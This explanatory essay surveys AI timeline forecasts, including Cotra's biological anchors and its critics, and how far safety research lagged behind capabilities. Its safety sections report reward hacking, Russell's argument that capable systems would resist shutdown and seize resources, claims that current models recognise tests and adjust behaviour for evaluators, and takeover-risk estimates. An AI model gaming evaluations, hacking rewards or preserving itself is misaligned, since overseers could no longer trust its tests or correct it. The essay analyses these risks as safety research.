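Carey also compared these quantities with the human brain. By a middling estimate, a computer simulating a brain would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. Simulating the 18 years it takes to grow up would then require about 7 million petaflop/s-days. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child, a training run of that size might give it an adult's abilities. On the 2018 trend, a laboratory would have reached that size around the end of 2021. GPT-6 Astra passed it in 2026, at nearly 11 million. But estimates of the brain's speed varied so much that the milestone could have been anywhere from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, to 70 trillion.

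### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned comparisons of this kind into a probability for every year. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread its graphs on social media.

She first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took six comparisons from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. According to a guide from Epoch AI, the anchors together received 90 percent of the weight. The remaining 10 percent covered the chance that all of them were far too low.

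| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
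| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work through. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a thousand times fewer than Carey's figure for simulating one in detail. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, so the total is

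10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

GPT-3 had used about a third of that and was plainly not transformative. Inventions are also usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Cotra therefore raised the figure to a median of about 10²⁸.

The second step was to project what a laboratory could afford. Let M be the money that someone will spend on a single training run in a given year, H the number of operations that a dollar buys, and E the improvement in algorithms since 2020. If R is the compute required with 2020 methods, then

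P(transformative AI is affordable by that year) = P(R ≤ M × H × E).

Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, with that number doubling about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, until it hit a cap of 1 percent of national income. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years.

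On these assumptions, in 2027 M is $2 billion, H is 7 × 10¹⁷ and E is about 7, which multiply to roughly 10²⁸ operations. Someone who believed only in the lifetime anchor should therefore have given a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2027. The evolution anchor calls for about 10⁴¹ operations, so someone who believed only in that one would have needed ten trillion times as much computation to give the same odds. Cotra weighted and combined all the anchors to estimate the probability of transformative AI by each year, which reached 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent around 2050.

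The first criticisms were of the weights Cotra gave her hypotheses. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that the economist David Roodman mainly objected to her "ecumenical" way of combining them. She had averaged rival accounts of AI progress using weights that came largely from intuition, whereas a statistician would try to use evidence to decide between the accounts. Little evidence was available, since no transformative model existed, but that is also a reason to trust the average less.

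*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the anchor covers the computation done by evolving creatures' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Text is easy to store and a video game is easy to run, but an environment rich enough to produce intelligence by natural selection might take far more computation to simulate than the creatures themselves. The anchor therefore might not be an upper limit, though some readers had treated it as one because they assumed AI could not need more computation than evolution did.

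Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that such comparisons could produce a date. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki's summary of the dispute, explains that he expected new methods to change how much compute AI needed. Evolution found good designs by blind chance, while a child learns a great deal from little experience. Yudkowsky thought new methods would probably make AI development less like evolution and more like a child's learning, so AI would arrive sooner than a steady trend would suggest.

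One reader commented on Cotra's draft that her framework assumed very little and resembled a climate model, in that people who disagreed could change the inputs. Someone who thought that data would run out before compute, for instance, could raise the compute requirement and make it fall more slowly. This is a good defence of the method but not of the date 2050, which was only as reliable as the numbers Cotra had put in.

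### Insiders' estimates and the effect of GPT-3

Karnofsky had no such model in 2016 when he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He relied on conversations with technical advisers and his own reading of recent progress. He called the figure only moderately robust, and said he would defend a chance of at least 1 percent with much more confidence. As a funder, he needed to know only whether the chance was large enough to justify spending money on the risks, so a lower bound was enough.

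Karnofsky's 20-year period ended in 2036, and Cotra later calculated a 15 percent probability for that year. The two figures are close but not independent, because Cotra worked at the organisation Karnofsky ran and chose her weights by judgment. Karnofsky later said he found her forecast the most informative.

OpenAI's employees expected powerful AI sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016, who gave HLMI even odds only by 2061. Karen Hao (2020) reported in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that the employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. They voted mostly for fun and their guesses varied widely, but half thought AGI likely within 15 years, or by 2035. They may have expected it sooner because they knew things that other researchers did not, or because people who already think AGI is close are more likely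 to join a company founded to build it.

Hao's article appeared in February 2020, before GPT-3. A month earlier, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's *loss*, which is lower the better the model predicts the next piece of text. If a laboratory divides its training compute, C, sensibly between a larger model and more data, loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The improvement is small, but it was so regular across models of very different sizes that a laboratory could predict how good a larger model would be at this one task before training it.

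GPT-3 then showed that as models got better at predicting text, they gained abilities that nobody had specifically trained. Contrary Research quotes Amodei recalling that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving with more compute and that "there's almost no end to this". The group also believed that scale alone would not give a model the right values. Several members, including Amodei, left to found Anthropic.

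Cotra had written most of her report by July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 appeared. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Progress since 2020 had surprised her. She had also decided that less capable systems would be enough to transform the world, and that training with quick feedback, the neural network anchor that needs the least compute, might produce them. She thought that regulation and the need for very large investments could still cause delays. Open Philanthropy's estimates for 2036 therefore rose from at least 10 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2020 and 35 percent in 2022.

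The wider field reacted later, since the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their HLMI date substantially only after ChatGPT.

### The models' inputs against the evidence of 2026

By 2026 forecasters could check each of Cotra's inputs. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged her close on the price of compute and the willingness to spend, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. She had not allowed for longer training runs. Her serious error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when they had improved by about 200 percent. Cotra had said at the time that she had spent less effort on this input than on any other.

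Over six years, growth of 30 percent a year multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by about 5, while growth of 200 percent a year, a tripling, multiplies it by 729. By 2026, algorithms had therefore contributed about 150 times more than Cotra expected. At the faster rate, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations were worth about 7 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms, far above the 10²⁸ that she had derived from the lifetime anchor. Anyone who had trusted that anchor alone should have expected transformative AI by then. The conversion to 2020 terms is rough, because algorithms that save compute on present tasks may save less on harder ones. Alexander concluded that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and that most informed guesses now fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

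Some evidence of faster progress was available in 2020. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It had halved every 16 months, so a given amount of compute went 68 percent further each year. Their result was for image recognition, which many people had concentrated on, so Cotra could reasonably have expected slower progress elsewhere. Language models improved faster still. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates in which the compute required halves every six to eight months.

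How much of AI's progress comes from algorithms depends on these rates. Suppose that doubling the compute and doubling the efficiency of the algorithms are equally valuable. With compute growing 4.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the share due to algorithms is

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.3) ≈ 43 percent.

Cotra's figure of 30 percent a year would have made it 15 percent. Estimates made by other methods vary more widely. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to greater scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in 2026, contains a guess that algorithms supply perhaps 60 to 80 percent of current progress.

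Anthropic's leaders also stress algorithms, without settling on how much of the progress they account for. McCandlish, by then at Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed the efficiency of Claude's training to rapid progress in algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's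 largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its experience may not be typical.

Training cost was also a less reliable guide. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its leading models in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). Cotra had forecast $1 billion for the most expensive training run anywhere in 2025, but a laboratory could evidently build a competitive model for much less.

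Kaplan's data also show a kind of progress that the 2020 scaling laws did not cover. After a model has learned to predict text, laboratories train it further by rewarding it for success at tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss at predicting text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The companies measured loss on different data, so comparisons of loss between companies mean little. Conversely, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years before, while measured capabilities had not sped up to match.

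Forecasts based on compute alone may soon become even less reliable. McCandlish expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grew little, as IT之家 also reported. In Cotra's model, algorithms improved at a fixed pace whatever AI could do, so the model left out this effect.

### The sceptics' dates

Many experts thought all these dates were much too early. Some expected another "AI winter", like the periods in the 1970s and 1980s when disappointed funders withdrew. OpenAI's compute data gave limited support to that expectation. When the company extended its analysis back to 1959, it found that the compute used in AI experiments had grown in line with Moore's law throughout, hardly affected by earlier winters.

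Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, thought that people consistently underestimated the time between a demonstration and a working product. In *My Dated Predictions*, posted on 1 January 2018, he predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. He also gave 2032 as the earliest date for driverless taxis that would take passengers between any two points they chose within a restricted area of a major American city. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a very similar service to the general public in San Francisco in June 2024. Its cars sometimes stop a short walk from the address, but Brooks was still about eight years too pessimistic. He correctly predicted that the carmakers who promised such cars by 2020 or 2021 would miss their dates.

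Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning, the dominant method in AI, needed too much data and could not reason reliably, and he warned that inflated expectations might bring on another AI winter. Instead, investment grew enormously, and most of the progress came from descendants of the method he criticised.

Marcus's most easily checked prediction dates from May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet about the state of AI in 2029. Marcus would win if AI could do fewer than three of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Work on the last task was well advanced by December 2026, when Radar Digital reported that Google DeepMind was using AI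 to turn thousands of scientific papers into verifiable code. With three years left, AI seems least likely to manage the cooking task. Whether it passes the film, novel and code tasks depends on how strictly a judge reads "reliably".

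## How far safety work was thought to be behind

The surveys and Cotra's model estimated when powerful AI would arrive but not when safety work would be ready, so they gave only one of the two dates needed to measure the safety lag. People who wanted to know how far behind safety work was looked at the problems researchers had not solved, the money and staff available to solve them, and what experts thought of the danger.

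### Five unsolved problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues grouped accidents by where the designer's plan fails. Sometimes the objective is wrong, because it omits things that matter (side effects) or because the system can satisfy it without doing what the designer intended (reward hacking). Sometimes the designer knows what the system should do but cannot practically check every decision (scalable oversight). A system with the right objective can still do harm by trying something dangerous while it learns (safe exploration) or by applying what it learned in one setting to another where it doesn't work (distributional shift). The paper illustrates all five problems with an office-cleaning robot.

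| Problem | How the cleaning robot might fail |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It damages the walls while moving a box, because its reward depends only on the box |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess with something it cannot see through, and so finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can rarely ask the owners |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
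| Distributional shift | It cleans a factory floor by methods that were safe only in an office |

Researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less about the other problems. For side effects, the obvious remedies all had flaws. One was to penalize a robot according to how much the room had changed since it started. But the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. Another was to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. This avoids the first problem, but standing still is not always safe, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

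Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising *empowerment*, a measure of how much information the robot's actions carry about what happens next. A robot that can either press a button or leave it alone has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million homes. In 2016, then, researchers did not have a satisfactory definition of a side effect or a way to prevent one.

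The list of five problems is good evidence that the work was unfinished, but nobody could use it to estimate when the work would be done, because one problem might take a year and another thirty. Amodei and colleagues also chose problems that were ready for experiments in 2016, so they would have left out any that appear only in much more capable systems.

### Money and people

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, Seb Farquhar estimated spending by organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The total roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme of this kind. Farquhar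 forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which he called a very loose guess.

Very few researchers worked on AI safety. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Work on institutions grew more slowly than technical work. Budgets for AI strategy rose by about 20 percent in 2016, while total spending doubled.

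Farquhar's method probably exaggerated the growth. The companies published no safety budgets, so he asked researchers how they divided their time and assumed that each full-time person cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. A researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore add ten times as much to the total without doing any more work, and several had recently done so. But he left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, some of which might prove useful. Under the engineers' meaning of safety, the field was much larger than he estimated.

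He did not compare these sums with spending on AI capabilities, but the gap was plainly enormous. By Carey's figure, training AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, so one experiment in 2017 cost roughly as much as Farquhar expected the whole safety field to spend that year. The four technical groups had about a dozen safety researchers between them. By contrast, 1,634 people had published at just two machine learning conferences in 2015. (The comparison leaves out academics who worked on safety with grants, so it somewhat overstates the imbalance.)

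But a small field is not necessarily a late one, because nobody knew how much work the problem needed. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems* who led alignment research at OpenAI, took the small numbers mainly as a reason to join. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, he guessed that failures of alignment would cost the world 10 percent of the expected value of its future. A thorough effort might halve that loss, and one more person might contribute a thousandth of the improvement:

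0.001 × 0.05 = 1/20,000 of the value of the future.

He thought this a good return on one career, though he also said that all his numbers were "very made up".

The safety field has grown a great deal since then. *Safety Research & Resources*, a web page that tracks the field, estimates that it had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and says that capabilities research grew faster. These figures are rough, and the page's comparison of spending is not credible. It puts safety funding at 0.0004 percent of world output, about $440 million a year, and says this is at most one ten-thousandth of the funding for capabilities research. That would put capabilities funding at $4.4 trillion a year or more, far above what the AI companies spend.

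### What machine learning researchers thought

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. They report that 48 percent of respondents wanted more priority and 12 percent wanted less, though the answers in their table add up to 47 and 11 percent, probably because of rounding. Another 41 percent wanted no change. Grace and colleagues did not tell respondents how much safety research was under way, so those who wanted more may not have known how few people worked in the field.

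Respondents also divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it would exist at some point. The median probabilities were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 percent for "on balance good", 10 percent for "on balance bad" and 5 percent for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). AI Impacts found it remarkable that scientists gave their own project a one-in-twenty chance of ending so badly, but acknowledged that people may handle small probabilities poorly. The 5 percent is a judgment about the outcome after whatever safety work the respondent expected, so someone who thought the problem very hard but expected a solution in time could have given the same answer as someone who thought there was hardly a problem.

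The answers about an argument by Stuart Russell, which the survey summarised, are more revealing. Russell worried that a machine might be very good at making decisions but have the wrong goal. If its choices affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values for even a slight gain. For example, a system that runs a greenhouse purely for the weight of its tomatoes might drain the local reservoir to grow one more kilogram. Russell added that a capable enough system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help it finish almost any task.

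| Question about Russell's problem | Lower answers | Middle answer | Higher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important? | Not real or not important: 30% | Moderately: 31% | Very, or among the most important in the field: 39% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Less: 63% | As valuable: 28% | More: 8% |
| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Easier: 26% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 33% |

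AI Impacts found "broad support" in these results for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, since 70 percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important and more than a third thought work on it at least as valuable as other work. But nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable to work on in 2016 than other problems in AI. Many researchers evidently believed that the danger was real but could wait. Similarly, when 74 respondents described what people most often misunderstood about the risks, the most common answer, given by 13, was that people underestimated how far away AGI was.

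### The missing theory

MIRI was much more pessimistic. Its researchers thought that the field lacked the basic theory needed to make a very capable machine pursue the right goal, and that laboratories could not make up for this by testing systems and fixing them. Christiano, who had argued with them for years, said in the 2019 interview that, as he understood it, they thought it was probably impossible to align "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built by something like existing methods. He said they also thought that large organisations struggle to get even ordinary things right, so every extra step that safety requires is another chance to fail. The Berkeley researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, added that MIRI expected trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work.

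One of MIRI's arguments was an analogy with evolution, which selected people for success in reproducing but left them with goals of their own. Training might similarly produce an intelligent system with goals that its trainers never chose. Christiano answered that breeders could probably produce an animal that was slightly cleverer than people and also docile, if they tried, and that the animal could then help breed its successor. MIRI replied that the animal might not stay friendly if its intelligence or circumstances changed radically. Neither side could test its claim, and Christiano admitted that they had made little progress in resolving the disagreement.

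MIRI and Christiano disagreed partly about what counts as being ready. MIRI wanted assurance that an advanced AI would remain safe and would also build safe successors. Christiano wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as people were in, so that they could deal with the generation after. His standard is easier to meet, so safety work would be less far behind when measured against it, even if both sides agreed on every technical point.

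MIRI's view did not soften as the field grew. In *The Problem*, an introductory piece, MIRI staff (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

### Problems that show themselves in time

Around the end of the period, AI Impacts interviewed researchers who thought AI would probably turn out safe without special effort. It sought out optimists, so the interviews record their reasons but don't show how common their view was.

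Christiano saw four ways things might go well, any one of which might be enough. The problem might not be serious, ordinary trial and error might deal with it, researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might see the danger and decide not to build the system. He gave the third at least a one-in-three chance. If each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only one time in 16. But he pointed out that they are not independent, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the system anyway.

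He also didn't see the lack of progress so far as strong evidence that the problem was very hard. In his experience, a clean mathematical problem is usually either impossible or solvable with moderate effort, and researchers often fail at first and then succeed after ten years. Shah disagreed. He thought alignment might be one of the messy problems that take longer, because nobody could state it without vague ideas such as a system "trying" to do something.

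In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah nevertheless gave a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in catastrophic ones. He could hardly imagine an AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had first caught a weaker system deceiving people. He thought better systems might also be easier to understand, because they would come to use concepts similar to human ones.

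All this depends on gradual progress, as Shah acknowledged. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 70 percent, though with great uncertainty. If q is the probability of such a jump, the two estimates together require

0.7 × q ≤ 0.1, so q ≤ 0.14.

He must therefore have put the chance of a sudden jump at no more than about one in seven. The 2016 survey respondents had a similar view, giving a median probability of 10 percent that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI.

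Gradual progress only helps if laboratories fix the causes of failures and not just the symptoms. As evidence that they would, Shah cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. But companies kept using those systems during the research, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. In his example, safety work lagged behind deployment and society could tolerate the lag. This is less reassuring about a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

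Adam Gleave, another researcher interviewed, thought there was about a 10 percent chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI believed. He expected researchers to have much more powerful techniques to use for safety as AGI came closer. He thought they neglected the problem in 2019 because it seemed too early to work on it.

### Nothing yet to study

According to the Alignment Newsletter, the economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries, because he saw intelligence as a large collection of modest tools that people will have to discover one by one. He thought that safety research works much better with a concrete design to examine, so most of the work in 2019 would be wasted, though a hundred or so people could keep watch. He also worried that the thousands of enthusiasts who followed the subject would predict disaster too confidently, and that the public would stop listening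 when it failed to come.

Hanson thought safety work was hardly behind at all, because the systems it was meant to make safe had not yet been designed. This view is reasonable if powerful AI is centuries away and progress is steady, but much less so if the design appears only a few years before mass deployment. By 2019, many people inside the AI laboratories thought they already had the beginnings of such a design.

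### No figure in years

None of these people published an estimate of the safety lag in years. Dafoe's two years of work on a finished system was a hypothetical case, and Christiano's ten years described difficult problems in general. Shah did give a date for AGI, with even odds by about 2039. Anyone who treated ten years from 2019 as a forecast for alignment could have combined the two:

L = S − F = 2029 − 2039 = −10 years.

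Safety work would then finish a decade early. But the same timeline leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives before 2029, in which case safety work would finish late. MIRI would also have rejected the date for S altogether. Views on S differed too widely for an average to mean much.

### Safety readiness in 2026

By 2026, safety research had become part of ordinary product development, as the optimists had hoped. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), members of Google DeepMind's safety team, said the team was focusing more on getting its methods into production.

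Warning signs had also appeared before any catastrophe, as Shah had expected. In 2019 Christiano had said that he would become more worried if an AI behaved well only to win people's trust and then betrayed it, despite modest efforts to prevent this. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said that AI systems could now recognise tests and were already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator. This makes betrayal harder to detect, though it is not itself betrayal, and weakens the kind of evidence manufacturers would normally rely on.

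Christiano had become far more alarmed. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he now saw a "high risk" that within three years AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk of such a takeover in the following year alone at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This is not directly comparable with his 10 percent figure from 2019, which was the share of the future's value that he expected to lose, whenever AI arrived. He had also said in 2019 that the loss would be greater if AI came soon, so his earlier view already implied some of the change.

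Christiano also did not think the methods were ready. The podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better grading and fixes for reward hacking, one of the five problems of 2016, would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope was that AI systems would find the solution themselves while they were rapidly improving. Shah remained more optimistic, though he did not count the good behaviour of current models as strong evidence, because they were not yet capable enough to pose the problems that had first worried him.

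## When safety work should begin if the date is unknown

Safety researchers in the 2010s did not know when powerful AI would arrive or how long their work would take, but they still had to decide what to do each year. Some thought most technical work should wait until people understood the systems better. Others wanted to start at once in case AI came early. A third option was to wait for an unmistakable sign that AI was close, which in practice meant doing nothing yet.

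### Which work can wait

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) The reason he gave for delay was *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger was larger, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

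Four other effects favour an early start, though mostly on work other than technical research. *Course setting* matters early because a field that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it finds out sooner. *Self-improvement*, such as education or better organisation, is worth more when there are more years left to benefit from it. *Growth* means using labour to get more labour. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work two or three decades later, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of later work. Only *serial depth* favours early technical research for its own sake. Some research has to happen in stages, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

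Relying on Müller and Bostrom's survey, he placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended spending a decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting before doing most of the research on specific dangers. He still wanted some research early on because it could show whether the risk was credible and win other academics' respect, and because a movement without concrete results would struggle to keep its members.

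Ord's "less than a tenth" was a guess, and it now looks too pessimistic for at least some of the early work. Reward hacking, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, was still a problem ten years later, in systems unlike any that existed in 2016. They had looked for problems that should matter more as AI grew stronger, which partly remedies nearsightedness. But they had only identified the problem, and a solution worked out in 2016 might have been less useful by then.

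### Preparing for the less likely case

Uncertainty about the date made the case for early technical work much stronger. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared a little extra work on making AI safe if roughly human-level AGI arrives within 20 years, by about 2035, with a little extra work on making it safe if AGI arrives in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone he knew of thought the later arrival much more likely. But only people working in the next 20 years could help with the earlier one, while the later one would also receive decades of subsequent work.

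In his model, the value v of one extra unit of work is the probability p of facing the problem multiplied by the chance m that the extra unit solves it:

v = p × m.

To estimate m, he used the fact that nobody knew how hard the problem was. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. If every order of magnitude is about equally plausible, each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of the total effort r that the problem receives before the deadline:

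P(success) = a + b ln r, so one extra unit adds about b / r.

An extra researcher-year is thus worth ten times as much to a field that will do 1,000 researcher-years of work in time as to one that will do 10,000. Cotton-Barratt also included a factor n for the relevance of present work, to allow for Ord's nearsightedness, so that m = b × n / r. When one problem is compared with the other, the constant b cancels and three ratios remain:

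v(soon) / v(late) = p(soon)/p(late) × n(soon)/n(late) × r(late)/r(soon).

The last ratio has the late problem in the numerator because an extra unit of effort adds less to that problem the more effort other people will put into it. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
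| Relevance of present work, soon to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort before the deadline, late to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, late to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the result is

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

This model assumes that present work has no influence on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and both fields grow exponentially. If a field has done h units so far, one more unit raises its total by a fraction 1/h, and its total stays higher by that fraction ever after. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, the benefit is the same whenever AI arrives. The comparison then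 needs only the probabilities and the amount of work already done:

v(soon) / v(late) = p(soon)/p(late) × h(late)/h(soon) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, work on the late case was 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and noted that the second probably favours late work too much, because no field grows exponentially for 70 years.

The estimates matter more than the choice of model. In the first model, early-case work is about an eighth as valuable as late-case work if every ratio takes its lowest estimate (0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.12), and 153 times as valuable if every ratio takes its highest (1.7 × 3 × 30). Cotton-Barratt observed that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. All the estimates came from a single institute, and there were only five for three of the ratios. He concluded only that neither kind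 of work was better by several orders of magnitude and that researchers were perhaps neglecting the early case.

The models are more useful for showing how likely early AI has to be before it deserves priority. With the other medians unchanged, the first model favours early-case work if the chance that AGI arrives in the first 20 years, given that it arrives within 70, is above about 6 percent. The growth model's threshold is 25 percent. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 15 percent by 2036 falls between those thresholds, so someone who accepted it and these medians would have had to choose between the models. Her 2022 forecast of 35 percent is above both thresholds, so either model would have favoured early-case work.

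Cotton-Barratt also gave a social reason why people might neglect the early case. Suppose the chance that AI comes soon really is 1 percent, given what anyone can know. In the other 99 percent of cases, people will later understand AI better, and the danger will seem to have been nearly zero all along. Anyone who spent 20 years preparing for it will appear to have wasted them. He also saw a risk that if researchers preparing for early AI sounded sure it was coming and it didn't appear, people might dismiss later, better-founded warnings.

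### The argument against waiting for a sign

Yudkowsky thought fear of looking foolish explained much of the inaction on AI, and that no future event would remove that fear. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. When two of the three were actors who pretended not to care, the real subject responded only 10 percent of the time. People look at one another to judge whether there is an emergency, while all of them are trying to look calm.

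Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a fire alarm is, but that an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought many people were waiting for a similar signal about AGI before they took safety seriously, and he gave several reasons to expect that it would never come.

Stuart Russell answered the claim that AGI was too distant for useful safety work by comparing the situation to learning that aliens would land in thirty years. Nobody would ignore the news until year 29. Yudkowsky added that a person with a real plan to start later could say which tasks should begin when, and he took the absence of any such schedule as a sign of procrastination.

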